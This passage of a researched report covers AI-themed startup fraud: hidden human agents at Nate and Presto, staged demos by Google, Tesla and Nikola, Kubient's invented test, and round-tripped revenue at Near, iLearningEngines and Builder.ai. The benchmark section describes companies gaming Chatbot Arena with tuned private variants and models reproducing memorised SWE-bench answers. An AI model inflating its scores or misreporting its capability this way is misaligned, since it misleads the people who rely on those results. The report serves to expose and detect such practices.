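| 97% | 30 | $0.08 | $0.92 | 4 |
| 62% | 380 | $0.44 | $0.56 | 48 |
| 0% | 1,000 | $1.08 | –$0.08 | 125 |

At 10,000 orders a day, the most automated company makes about $8,900 a day, the middle one makes $5,400, and the one without automation loses $800, a loss that grows with every new customer. An investor who knows only the success rate can't tell the three companies apart.

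Startups can also overstate their success rates. According to the SEC's short case notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Nate completed fewer transactions than Saniger claimed.

### Presto Automation

Presto Automation, a California company, got most of its revenue from tablets that let restaurant customers pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on a stock exchange to buy a private business. Presto wanted investors to see it as a fast-growing AI company, so it promoted Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-throughs.

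But Presto had no voice AI of its own that was ready for restaurants. According to the SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto licensed the technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, shortly before announcing the merger in November 2021. For the next ten months, Hi Auto's technology ran every Presto Voice unit in commercial use. Investor documents still referred to "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". One press release mentioned developing the product in partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC found that this didn't tell investors how much Presto depended on its supplier.

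Building a product on another firm's model is normal, and often wiser than training one, but it changes what an investor is buying. The supplier can raise its prices or stop selling, and competitors can license the same model. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest voice customer if its supplier, Hi Auto, ended their relationship. They couldn't tell from a public filing that discussed the relationship. Theranos had hidden a similar dependence years earlier, when it ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines.

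Presto began using its own speech recognition in restaurants in September 2022, the month the merger closed and investors bought about $55.5 million of shares in a related private sale. The software turned the driver's words into text. An off-site agent, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and typed in the order, and the software then read a confirmation aloud. This version couldn't process any order without an agent. Yet Presto claimed in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated human order taking.

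Presto also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted an intervention only when someone in the restaurant stepped in, not when the agents abroad did. If those agents typed all of 1,000 orders and restaurant staff helped with 50, Presto's method would give a non-intervention rate of 95%, even though none of the orders was automated. An analyst who covered the stock had assumed that any human involvement counted as an intervention.

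In January 2023, a Presto executive expressed concern that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives voiced similar concerns. In August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, the company was still claiming that Presto Voice took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

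Presto corrected its claims in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it named Hi Auto and disclosed the off-site agents. In November it reported that more than 70% of orders needed an agent. In December it explained that the 70% figure applied only to the few restaurants testing its newest version, and that agents were involved in every order at most of the others. It also said its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, so its claim of 95% had been too high even under the company's generous definition.

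The newer version shows that the share of orders entered by human agents can fall. Agents entered every order in the version Presto launched in September 2022, and about 70% in the version it began testing nine months later. If Presto had published those two figures from the start, investors could have judged for themselves what the progress was worth. Presto had come closer to this kind of disclosure by 2024, when it warned shareholders in a quarterly report that the business could suffer if it failed to "optimize the number of human agents" and so lower its cost per unit (Presto Automation, 2024).

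Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine. Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm represented Presto, see the criminal case against Saniger as a much harsher response to similar facts. Both companies relied on workers abroad and told investors otherwise. But the SEC charged Presto under a rule that requires only negligence, whereas prosecutors accuse Saniger of deliberately hiding the workers, and the SEC accuses him of selling his own shares while he hid them. By the time of the settlement, Presto had sold its assets to a group led by the venture firm Remus Capital, and the business had become Presto Phoenix, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

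### What exposes the practice

**Response times** are the easiest thing for an outsider to check. Software usually takes about as long at midnight as at noon, while clerks slow down when they are short-staffed or many orders arrive together. Nate's purchases supposedly took 10 seconds, so delays of hours should have raised questions. Timing works less well for conversations. Presto's human agents typed while the driver waited, and its executives had decided not to switch to Presto's own system until it matched Hi Auto's in speed and accuracy.

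An unannounced load test makes clerks easier to spot. If a company secretly employs 100 clerks who each need six minutes per order, and a tester places 500 orders at once, the first 100 will finish after about six minutes and the last after half an hour. Software with enough computing power would finish all 500 at nearly the same time. Testers need accounts that the company can't link to an investor, because a company with a list like Nate's would move those orders to the front of the queue. A slow result doesn't prove that people are doing the work, since software can also run short of capacity and stores may block a burst of purchases. The storm in the Philippines tested the same thing by accident, because bad weather there shouldn't delay software running in a data center elsewhere.

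**Costs** are harder to disguise. Doubling the number of orders should add little to the wage bill if software does the work, but it roughly doubles the clerks' hours if they do it. An investor can check this against payroll and contractor invoices. At the company with 10,000 orders a day and a claimed automation rate of 97%, clerks should handle 300 orders, which is 30 hours of work. If the contractor bills for 1,000 hours a day, either each of those orders takes more than three hours or the clerks are handling all 10,000.

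Invoices that show a large staff abroad need careful reading, because those workers may be doing jobs such as customer service or data labeling rather than the work credited to the AI. The widely repeated story that 700 engineers posed as Builder.ai's chatbot was false, although the company did employ many engineers. Invoices can also reveal an undisclosed third-party model, since the supplier will charge for it. An investor can ask which parts of the product would keep working if that supplier cut off access.

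**Logs of human actions** are the most direct evidence of how much work people do. Most systems that pass work to clerks record who opened each order, when, and what they changed, because managers need this to assign work and pay people. The investor should take a random sample of all orders received, including those that failed, and count any action by any person anywhere as an intervention. That definition would have included Presto's off-site agents. The investor should also check the logs against the invoices, so that a company can't hide human work by deleting the clerks' entries.

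A company with good reasons to keep such data from competitors can still show it to an investor who signs a confidentiality agreement. Nate had already put its automation rate on a dashboard, so an investor with access could have checked Saniger's figures in minutes.

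## Staged demonstrations and invented test results

Few investors see a dashboard like Nate's. Most see a demonstration, either a video or a session the company arranged, and perhaps a few test scores. An honest demonstration proves that the system did the task once, which can mean a lot if nobody thought the task possible. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, which inputs it can handle, or how much help it had.

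### How real footage misleads

If a robot folds a shirt correctly in 20% of its attempts and its maker films 20 takes, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1.2%. The maker has about a 98.8% chance of getting at least one good take, and can publish that one and delete the rest. Statisticians call this a selection effect, since the viewer sees the take only because it was the best one.

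| Robot's success rate | Chance that one announced attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

With enough takes, a robot that works 20% of the time and one that works 90% of the time will both almost certainly yield a good video, so the video can't help an investor tell them apart. Live attempts that the company announces in advance can help, because five successes in five attempts are about 1,800 times as likely from the 90% robot as from the 20% one.

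The arithmetic holds only if each take is independent of the others. A robot that always fails on silk will fail in all 20 takes, so its maker has to film it with something easier, such as a stiff cotton shirt that someone has already laid flat. A car company can similarly choose a route and prepare the car for it.

Editing can also join pieces of failed runs into a successful one. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in 11% of attempts. But if the maker films each step five times, there is a 99.7% chance of having a good take of every step to join into one video. Cuts and faster playback also hide delays, which matter to anyone who has to wait for the product or pay for its running time.

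Someone off camera may help the system, as when Nate's engineers allegedly stood by during investors' test purchases. A company may also present a computer simulation or animation as a recording, in which case the viewer has no evidence that the system has done the task even once.

### Google's Gemini video

Google's 2023 video of its AI model Gemini is a mild case, because the model was real and produced the answers. Google had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, but in the video it seemed to watch a person's hands and drawings and talk about them as they changed. *How it’s Made* (Chen, 2023), a post Google published the day it introduced Gemini, walks through some of these images and prompts.

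When given a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors only when given all three hand signs together and a typed hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt numbered the cups, included a notation for tracking the ball, and showed two worked swaps before the one Gemini had to solve. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes got the trick wrong, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups. A person also chose the images, so Gemini didn't have to pick out the important moments from a continuous video.

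According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout". The description, which viewers had to expand, added that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and linked to more information. The on-screen notice covered the editing but not the still images or the typing.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said that all the prompts and answers were real and that Google had only shortened parts. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that viewers thought they were watching a live conversation.

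The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video so that it no longer appears in searches, but it can still be seen alongside the post explaining how Google made it. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

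### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

Tesla went further than Google by making an explicit claim about what its car could already do. Its video, released in October 2016, shows a Model X traveling from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Tesla stated on screen that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and added, "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

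In a sworn pretrial deposition in July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the company made the video. The lawsuit concerned a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. Elluswamy's team made the video at Musk's request, according to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The car used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance, and drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show a car parking with nobody inside, it hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

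Elluswamy answered "It does not" when asked whether the video showed what a production Tesla could do at the time. He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". According to the news summary *Self-Driving Deception*, Bloomberg obtained emails in which Musk reportedly told staff he would make clear to viewers that the video showed future capabilities. But The Drive pointed out that the video's opening text was in the present tense.

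The testimony Reuters reported doesn't establish that anyone took over during the published run. The car may have completed the route by itself at least once, using technology that Tesla had not put in customers' cars. But the video omitted the failed attempts and any mention of the map. A lawyer for Huang's widow called the video "obviously misleading" without a disclaimer. Tesla, Musk and Elluswamy did not respond to Reuters. Tesla has told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when using Autopilot.

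### Nikola's truck on a slope

Nikola, an Arizona startup, planned to build hydrogen-powered trucks. In December 2016 its founder, Trevor Milton, unveiled a prototype called the Nikola One and told the audience that it "fully functions and works". According to the SEC's civil *Complaint* against Milton (2021), the truck's electrical parts ran on a cord from an outside power source, it had no fuel cell or hydrogen tanks, and its gearboxes were not assembled. The SEC also alleged that Nikola's chief engineer had warned Milton weeks earlier that the truck wouldn't be working in time.

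In early 2018 a supplier of truck parts used the prototype in a commercial. A trailer hauled it to the location, where the crew towed it to the top of a slope and filmed it rolling down, three times. Milton got hold of the footage, had an employee make a short clip from it and approved a version that played at two to three times real speed. Nikola posted it online with the caption "Behold, the Nikola One in motion".

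Because the video was sped up, the slope did not have to be steep. In a clip played at twice real speed, a truck doing 30 miles an hour appears to be doing 60. Ignoring friction and air resistance, a truck can reach 30 miles an hour by rolling down a drop of about 9 meters, which is hard to see when spread over a long road.

The clip was still online when Nikola's shares began trading in June 2020. That month, after Bloomberg reported that Milton had exaggerated what the 2016 truck could do, he tweeted that the truck could have been driven but that driving it hadn't been safe. Later that day he texted a board member that "[s]hare value went up after my response".

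In September, Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), accused Nikola of staging the video. Fortune (2020) reported that Hindenburg had tested the same stretch of road and found that a coasting vehicle could reach highway speed there. Hindenburg also had text messages from a former employee that seemed to confirm the accusation.

Nikola then admitted that the truck had been rolling downhill but denied misleading investors and said it had filmed a working truck in 2019, according to the BBC's *Nikola electric lorry just rolling downhill in promo video*. The company argued in a statement in Engadget's *The SEC is reportedly looking into Nikola's electric truck promises* that it had only described the truck as "in motion", never as "under its own propulsion".

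That defense is literally true but very weak. The posts paired the caption with claims about horsepower and acceleration, which implied that the truck was moving under its own power. A jury later convicted Milton of fraud, and he received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

### Kubient's invented test

Tesla and Nikola filmed real vehicles, but Kubient, a New York advertising-technology company, reported the results of a test that never happened. Advertisers pay according to how many people view an ad, so fraudsters write programs that generate fake views. Kubient said its product, Kubient Artificial Intelligence (KAI), could detect these views.

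In late 2019 Kubient agreed to run KAI on data from two related customers for $1.3 million. The customers never sent any data, according to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024). When the finance chief asked for KAI's reports to show the auditor, Kubient's president, Paul Roberts, had one employee fill folders named after the two customers with data from other clients. He told another employee to write "sample" reports, supposedly for bankers, and dictated the figures, including how much fraud KAI had found. When the employee asked for the underlying data, Roberts said there was none.

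The finance chief noticed that the reports covered a different amount of data than the invoices did. The SEC says he offered to change the reports to match the invoices, and did so with Roberts's approval.

When Kubient went public in August 2020, it told investors in its offering documents that KAI had caught "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than the customers' existing suppliers, or about four times as much. Even a real test with that result would have proved little by itself, because a program that flags more views may just be raising more false alarms. Investors would also need to know how many of the flagged views were really fake.

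In December 2020 a co-developer of KAI opened the folders, saw that the data belonged to other clients and told the head of the board's audit committee. Kubient began selling another $20.7 million of shares that same day. Roberts then wrote to the two customers, suggested that the test "may not have" used their data and offered to repeat it for free. They declined, saying they were very satisfied. An investor who had phoned them for a reference might well have heard the same, but they were hardly neutral, because Kubient had agreed to buy data from them for about as much as they paid for the test.

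Roberts, Kubient's former CEO, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the reports were based on "made-up metrics and no underlying data at all" (*Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*). Joshua Weiss, the former finance chief, accepted a court judgment in July 2026 without admitting the allegations (SEC, *Joshua A. Weiss*, 2026).

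### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test on which developers compare AI models. A company can choose which benchmark to report, which version of its model to test, and how many attempts to allow, even though a benchmark looks more objective than a video. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each question per attempt, it will score about 20% with one attempt per question, and about 67% if the company allows five attempts and counts any success.

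Meta's Llama 4 shows how the choice of model version can affect a test result. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Its announcement included a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

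LMArena then tested the version that people could download. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Meta replied that it often experiments with different variants. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

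Companies could also try out many versions on the site in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models there in the run-up to Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. On the chess-style scale that the site uses, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the other model. (Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which doesn't fit with this figure.)

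LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It points out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that the simulation's gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

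The disagreement is mostly about how much the variants really differ. The best of 20 scores drawn from a bell curve averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's estimate would require only about 5, roughly what chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes. As LMArena says, the effect of luck fades with new votes, but any real differences between variants remain. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, which suggests that such differences can be large, though each score had a margin of error of 20 to 30 points.

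LMArena argues that a good benchmark is meant to find the better variant. That's fair if the company releases that variant, and LMArena says it publishes scores only for public models. Willison, a software developer and blogger, objects that companies can still try dozens of models and keep the poor scores secret, which rewards gaming the test. LMArena has since said that if a company tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after the release.

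A model can also score well because its training data included the answers, and this can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and hidden tests check its repair. The original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

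OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen answers. OpenAI has stopped reporting its results on this benchmark and advises other developers to do the same.

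### What makes a demonstration fair

Companies have good reasons to show products before they are finished. Startup investors pay for what a company might build, and a prototype that works once is better evidence than a slide. Engineers also can't polish every feature before finding out whether anyone wants it. Elluswamy's explanation of the Tesla video is a version of this argument, and it would be a good one if Tesla had given viewers that explanation in 2016.

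To make a demonstration fair, a company should include a notice saying whether customers can get this version now, how many takes it filmed, and how many succeeded. The notice should also cover what people prepared beforehand or did during the run, and whether any footage was cut, sped up, or simulated. For a benchmark, the company should disclose the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts, and the scores of the variants it didn't release.

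Google and Tesla could have answered these questions and still had something impressive to show. Tesla's video, for example, could have carried a notice saying that the prototype was driving a route mapped in advance and that drivers had to take over in earlier runs. Nikola could not have done the same, because its truck was rolling downhill, and saying so would have left nothing to demonstrate.

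The notice also has to appear on the screen, where it stays with the video. Viewers copy and share clips without the text underneath, so an explanation in the description, like most of Google's, won't reach many of the people who watch them.

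## Invented customers and inflated revenue

Kubient's invented test also inflated its sales without bringing in much cash, because Kubient had agreed to buy data from the same two customers for about what it charged them. Several of the best-known "AI frauds" are accounting frauds of this kind, in which the software may work, and may even be AI, but the customers or the revenue do not exist.

Paying customers can seem like better evidence than a demonstration that a product works, so an investor may see no need to test a product that hundreds of businesses keep paying for. Investors also often value a growing software company at a multiple of its yearly revenue. At 20 times revenue, each invented $1 million adds $20 million to the valuation.

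### How money goes out and comes back as revenue

Round-tripping means sending money out and getting it back as a "sale". Suppose company A, a software startup, pays company B $10 million for marketing. B then pays A $10 million for software. Neither company wanted what it bought. A's accounts for the year change like this:

| | Without the deals | A pays B for marketing | B pays A for software | With both deals |
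|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20M | no change | +$10M | $30M |
| Costs | $25M | +$10M | no change | $35M |
| Profit | –$5M | –$10M | +$10M | –$5M |
| Cash at year end | $30M | –$10M | +$10M | $30M |

A's revenue has grown by half, from $20 million to $30 million, but it has no more cash or profit than before. At 20 times revenue, its valuation rises from $400 million to $600 million. B's revenue has also gone up by $10 million, so B may help without asking for a fee. The companies can then send the same $10 million back and forth again, and four round trips in a year would add $40 million to A's revenue.

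A loss-making startup can hide such deals more easily than a mature company, because investors expect it to spend heavily on marketing. Company A can even make the deals look profitable. If it records the $10 million payment as the purchase of a five-year license, only $2 million counts as a cost in the first year, and that year's profit rises by $8 million. The other $8 million reduces profits later, perhaps after the next funding round.

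Two companies can also buy from each other honestly, as when a marketing agency needs software and its supplier needs marketing. The question is whether each would have paid that price without the other deal. US accounting rules treat a payment to a customer as a discount, which reduces revenue, unless the seller gets a distinct product or service worth the money in return. Under those rules, the two deals in the table add nothing to A's revenue.

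Prosecutors say something similar happened at Near Intelligence, a data company that has since closed. In *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges against Near's former chief executive, Anil Mathews, its former finance chief, and the head of MobileFuse, an advertising company. The SEC alleges that the two companies exchanged inflated invoices, which added at least $37.3 million to Near's reported revenue between May 2021 and September 2023, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Charges Ex-Near Intelligence CEO for Alleged Fraud* (2026).

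MobileFuse was Near's largest client. Inflated invoices between real business partners would be harder for an outsider to spot than a fake customer, because a real customer answers the phone and may have received something for its money. In July 2026 a judge set a January trial date for Mathews, who was in plea negotiations, according to Law360's *Data Co. Founder's $25M Fraud Trial Set For January*.

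### iLearningEngines

iLearningEngines, based in Maryland, marketed an AI platform for training employees and automating business tasks. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in April 2024 by merging with a SPAC, the kind of shell company that Presto also used. Its stock ticker was AILE. The company reported $421 million in revenue for 2023, more than 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users.

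In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of Harish Chidambaran, the founder and former chief executive of iLearningEngines, and Farhan Naqvi, its former finance chief. Prosecutors allege that sham customers and contracts accounted for at least 90% of the company's reported 2023 revenue. If so, its real revenue that year was at most about $42 million.

Many of iLearningEngines' customers were shell companies that belonged to employees, friends or relatives, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), a law firm's summary of the indictment. Information Age adds that the shells had websites and that some of these people posed as senior executives. In the alleged scheme, the shells signed contracts worth up to tens of millions of dollars a year. iLearningEngines then sent them money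 it had raised from investors and lenders, and they sent it back as payment for software.

Faking revenue this way takes less cash than the revenue figure suggests. A company with $40 million in the bank could, in theory, create $379 million in false revenue, 90% of the 2023 total, by sending the money out and back nine or ten times in the year. The payments may also have convinced an auditor, because the money from each "customer" did arrive in the company's account.

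One customer, which prosecutors call Entity 2, had supposedly agreed to pay $50 million a year. According to CFO Dive, a prospective investor found "no trace" of it and called this a red flag. Prosecutors allege that the executives responded by creating information about Entity 2 to show investors, and that Naqvi told one investor it was among the company's three biggest customers. They also allege that the company told its auditor it couldn't get a customer's financial statements, although the defendants controlled that customer.

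In its August 2024 report *iLearningEngines*, the short seller Hindenburg Research said that about 93% of iLearningEngines' 2023 revenue ran through one unnamed "Technology Partner", and the company's shares fell by more than half. Prosecutors allege that the defendants then gave a lender a false contract confirmation and circulated more money. The company, once worth as much as $1.5 billion, filed for bankruptcy that December.

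Lawyers for the two men did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Carrier Management reported. A federal court had already dismissed a related class action by investors in March, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), which represented Chidambaran. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged misstatements, scienter or a loss caused by the statements. The investors cannot file the same claims again.

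That ruling is of limited help to the defendants because the court decided only whether the investors' complaint was good enough to proceed, not whether the revenue was real. Investors in such cases generally can't demand a company's internal records until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, whereas prosecutors can subpoena bank records before charging anyone. A jury may now have to decide the case on evidence that the civil court never saw.

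AI helped to sell the shares, but the alleged lies are about customers and money. Debevoise describes the conduct as conventional accounting fraud, although prosecutors presented the case as a story about the AI boom. An investor could have had expert engineers test the platform without learning anything about Entity 2.

### Builder.ai's disappearing revenue

Builder.ai, a London app development company, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. They valued it at about $1.5 billion. Its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, promised that making an app would be as easy as ordering a pizza.

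In 2024 Builder.ai sought an emergency loan and gave lenders a sales forecast of $220 million for that year. In October it borrowed $50 million from a group led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. Over the next few months the estimate of 2024 revenue collapsed, according to Sun, in *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*, a Bloomberg story that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter:

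| Who produced the figure | 2024 revenue |
|---|---|
| Builder.ai's forecast to its lenders | $220 million |
| The board's checks, after Duggal asked for more money in December 2024 | nearly $100 million |
| An independent audit in 2025 | about $50 million |

*Qatar-backed Builder.ai collapses with sales in doubt* (Hamill-Stewart, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that put the company's 2024 sales at about $55 million, against an original forecast of $220 million. The newspaper also reported that Builder.ai would have to restate its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. The 2023 cut is more serious because Builder.ai had reported the $180 million as actual sales, whereas a forecast can be badly wrong without being dishonest.

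Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025) reported that in the summer of 2024 the company began lowering its estimates for the second half of the year, eventually by about 25%, after some sales channels "did not come through". If half of the $220 million was due in those six months, the cut would have left a forecast of about $190 million, still more than three times what the audit found.

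Former employees told Bloomberg that Builder.ai had inflated its sales by more than 20% on several occasions. Manpreet Ratia, who replaced Duggal as chief executive in early 2025, said that customer discounts might explain the discrepancies. Discounts could explain a 20% gap, but they could hardly explain a figure four times too high.

Resellers may explain part of the rest. According to the Financial Times, an internal investigation raised concerns about long-unpaid bills owed by resellers, many of them in the Middle East, that claimed to be selling Builder.ai's products to their own clients. A company can record a sale when it delivers to a reseller and expects to get paid, even if no final customer exists. The unpaid bill then counts as an asset, called a receivable, until the company admits that the money isn't coming. If unpaid bills had been the whole reason for the 2023 restatement,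 receivables would have grown by $135 million in a year, which anyone reading the balance sheet could have seen.

**Mutual billing** is the other alleged source of inflated revenue. Bloomberg reporters found documents showing that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian company that owns the news app Dailyhunt, routinely billed each other for about the same amounts between 2021 and 2024 (Sun, Bergen and Purnell, in *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say*). Builder.ai collected nearly $60 million for services such as app development, and paid VerSe and a subsidiary for services such as marketing. Unnamed people who knew about the deals said that in many cases neither company provided anything. The two apparently varied the dates and amounts of their invoices to avoid suspicion.

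VerSe denies all of this. Its co-founder, Umang Bedi, called the accusation "absolutely baseless and false", and the company said that outside organizations had verified the services and that the two firms did not routinely bill each other similar amounts. VerSe said it did $80 million of legitimate business with Builder.ai over three years, according to Storyboard18. Manchanada writes in *VerSe denies revenue manipulation charges, calls claims baseless and defamatory* that Bedi also showed a reporter monthly records of cloud-computing use with matching invoices from Builder.ai. These records are good evidence that VerSe received something, but they can't show whether it would have bought the service if Builder.ai had not been buying from VerSe.

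Deloitte, VerSe's auditor, found that the company lacked "appropriate internal controls" in the year to March 2024 over areas including its advertising revenue and its dealings with suppliers. It still signed off the accounts as "true and fair". Bedi called the problems common and said Deloitte had found no material misstatement.

Even if every payment from VerSe was bogus, those payments can't explain most of Builder.ai's missing revenue. The company's revenue figures were cut by $135 million for 2023 and $165 million for 2024, a total of $300 million. The $60 million from VerSe was spread over four years, and would be only a fifth of that total even if it had all come in 2023 and 2024.

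### A loan recalled and a bankruptcy

In February 2025 the board pushed Duggal out as chief executive, though he remained a director. It also authorized $75 million in new funding from existing investors. In May the lenders took the cash in Builder.ai's accounts, which Bloomberg reported was about $37 million and Ratia, in a memo to staff, put at more than $40 million.

In a memo that Silicon Canals reprinted, Ratia blamed the lenders, saying they had given repeated verbal assurances and then cited "technical covenant breaches", meaning broken loan conditions. Ratia wrote that quarterly spending had fallen from $40 million to $21 million and that the company was close to meeting its sales target for the quarter. The seizure left the company unable to pay its staff.

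The memo also lists $88 million of overdue bills from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. That is more than the $50 million in total sales the audit found for 2024. Amazon had agreed to halve the debt and take payment in installments, but the seizure also ended that plan. The lenders may have hastened Builder.ai's collapse, but the company was already in deep trouble.

Duggal and Builder.ai had denied misreporting, according to NeuronFeed. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reported that, as part of a US criminal inquiry, FBI officers served the former finance chief with a subpoena in August 2025 for his communications with the company's auditor. Prosecutors have also demanded Builder.ai's customer list and accounting policies, but the reporting mentions no demand for information about how its AI worked.

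### The 700 engineers who did not pose as an AI

Most people who have heard of Builder.ai probably know a different story, that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India typing replies. The claim made headlines within days of the bankruptcy news. The Financial Times traced it to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer passed it on to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and news outlets repeated it.

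The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, repeated the claim that Builder.ai had faked its AI with 700 engineers, then corrected it a week later in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* after interviewing former employees. About 15 engineers, most of them in Britain, had built a working code generator called Natasha CodeGen, which Builder.ai announced in December 2023.

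The generator gave a language model a description of a feature and had it plan the work, write tests, and then write the code. It submitted the code for review only if the code passed the tests. The models were OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Whenever a new model came out, the team ran its own coding tests and switched to whichever model did best.

The number 700 probably came from Builder.ai's other business, building apps for paying customers. It hired between 500 and 1,000 developers through outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and elsewhere to do much of that work. In 2024 they were working on more than 500 client apps. Builder.ai's 2021 marketing alluded to these developers, saying that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks".

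The newsletter also argues that people would have been too slow to write the chatbot's code by hand. A person needs perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to write code that a customer expects from a chatbot within a few minutes at most. Workers trying to keep up in 2024 would have used a language model themselves, so the company might as well have connected customers to the model directly, as Builder.ai did.

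The former employees have an interest in clearing their names, since some feared that the rumor would hurt their careers. But they described the system in detail, and recordings from April 2024 show it producing code. (One of the videos cuts out the few minutes that the system took. A similar edit made Google's Gemini look better.) Duggal's lawyer gave a consistent account, telling BusinessCloud (2025) that engineers worked alongside automation tools and language models.

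Builder.ai may not always have been candid about its AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, that it exaggerated its AI and relied on human engineers, which may be why the later viral story seemed so plausible. A code generator from 2023 refutes the viral story but not the 2019 report. Information Age was still repeating the viral story in its 2026 report on iLearningEngines.

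The rumor also misled people about how to avoid the next Builder.ai. Someone who believes it will test whether a startup's AI is real by timing its replies or asking it odd questions. Natasha CodeGen would have passed those tests even though the company's sales figures were wrong.

### Forged documents at GameOn and Joonko

iLearningEngines allegedly went to the trouble of moving real money. Two other startups are accused of simply forging the paperwork.

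GameOn, a San Francisco company, sold a chatbot to sports leagues and luxury brands. Some of its famous customers were real, but most of its paying customers paid $3,000 a month or less, according to the indictment, *USA v. Alexander Beckman and Valerie Lau Beckman* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025). GameOn paid one of the four major American sports leagues hundreds of thousands of dollars and got nothing back. It never earned more than $1 million in a year, yet it raised money at a $400 million post-money valuation.

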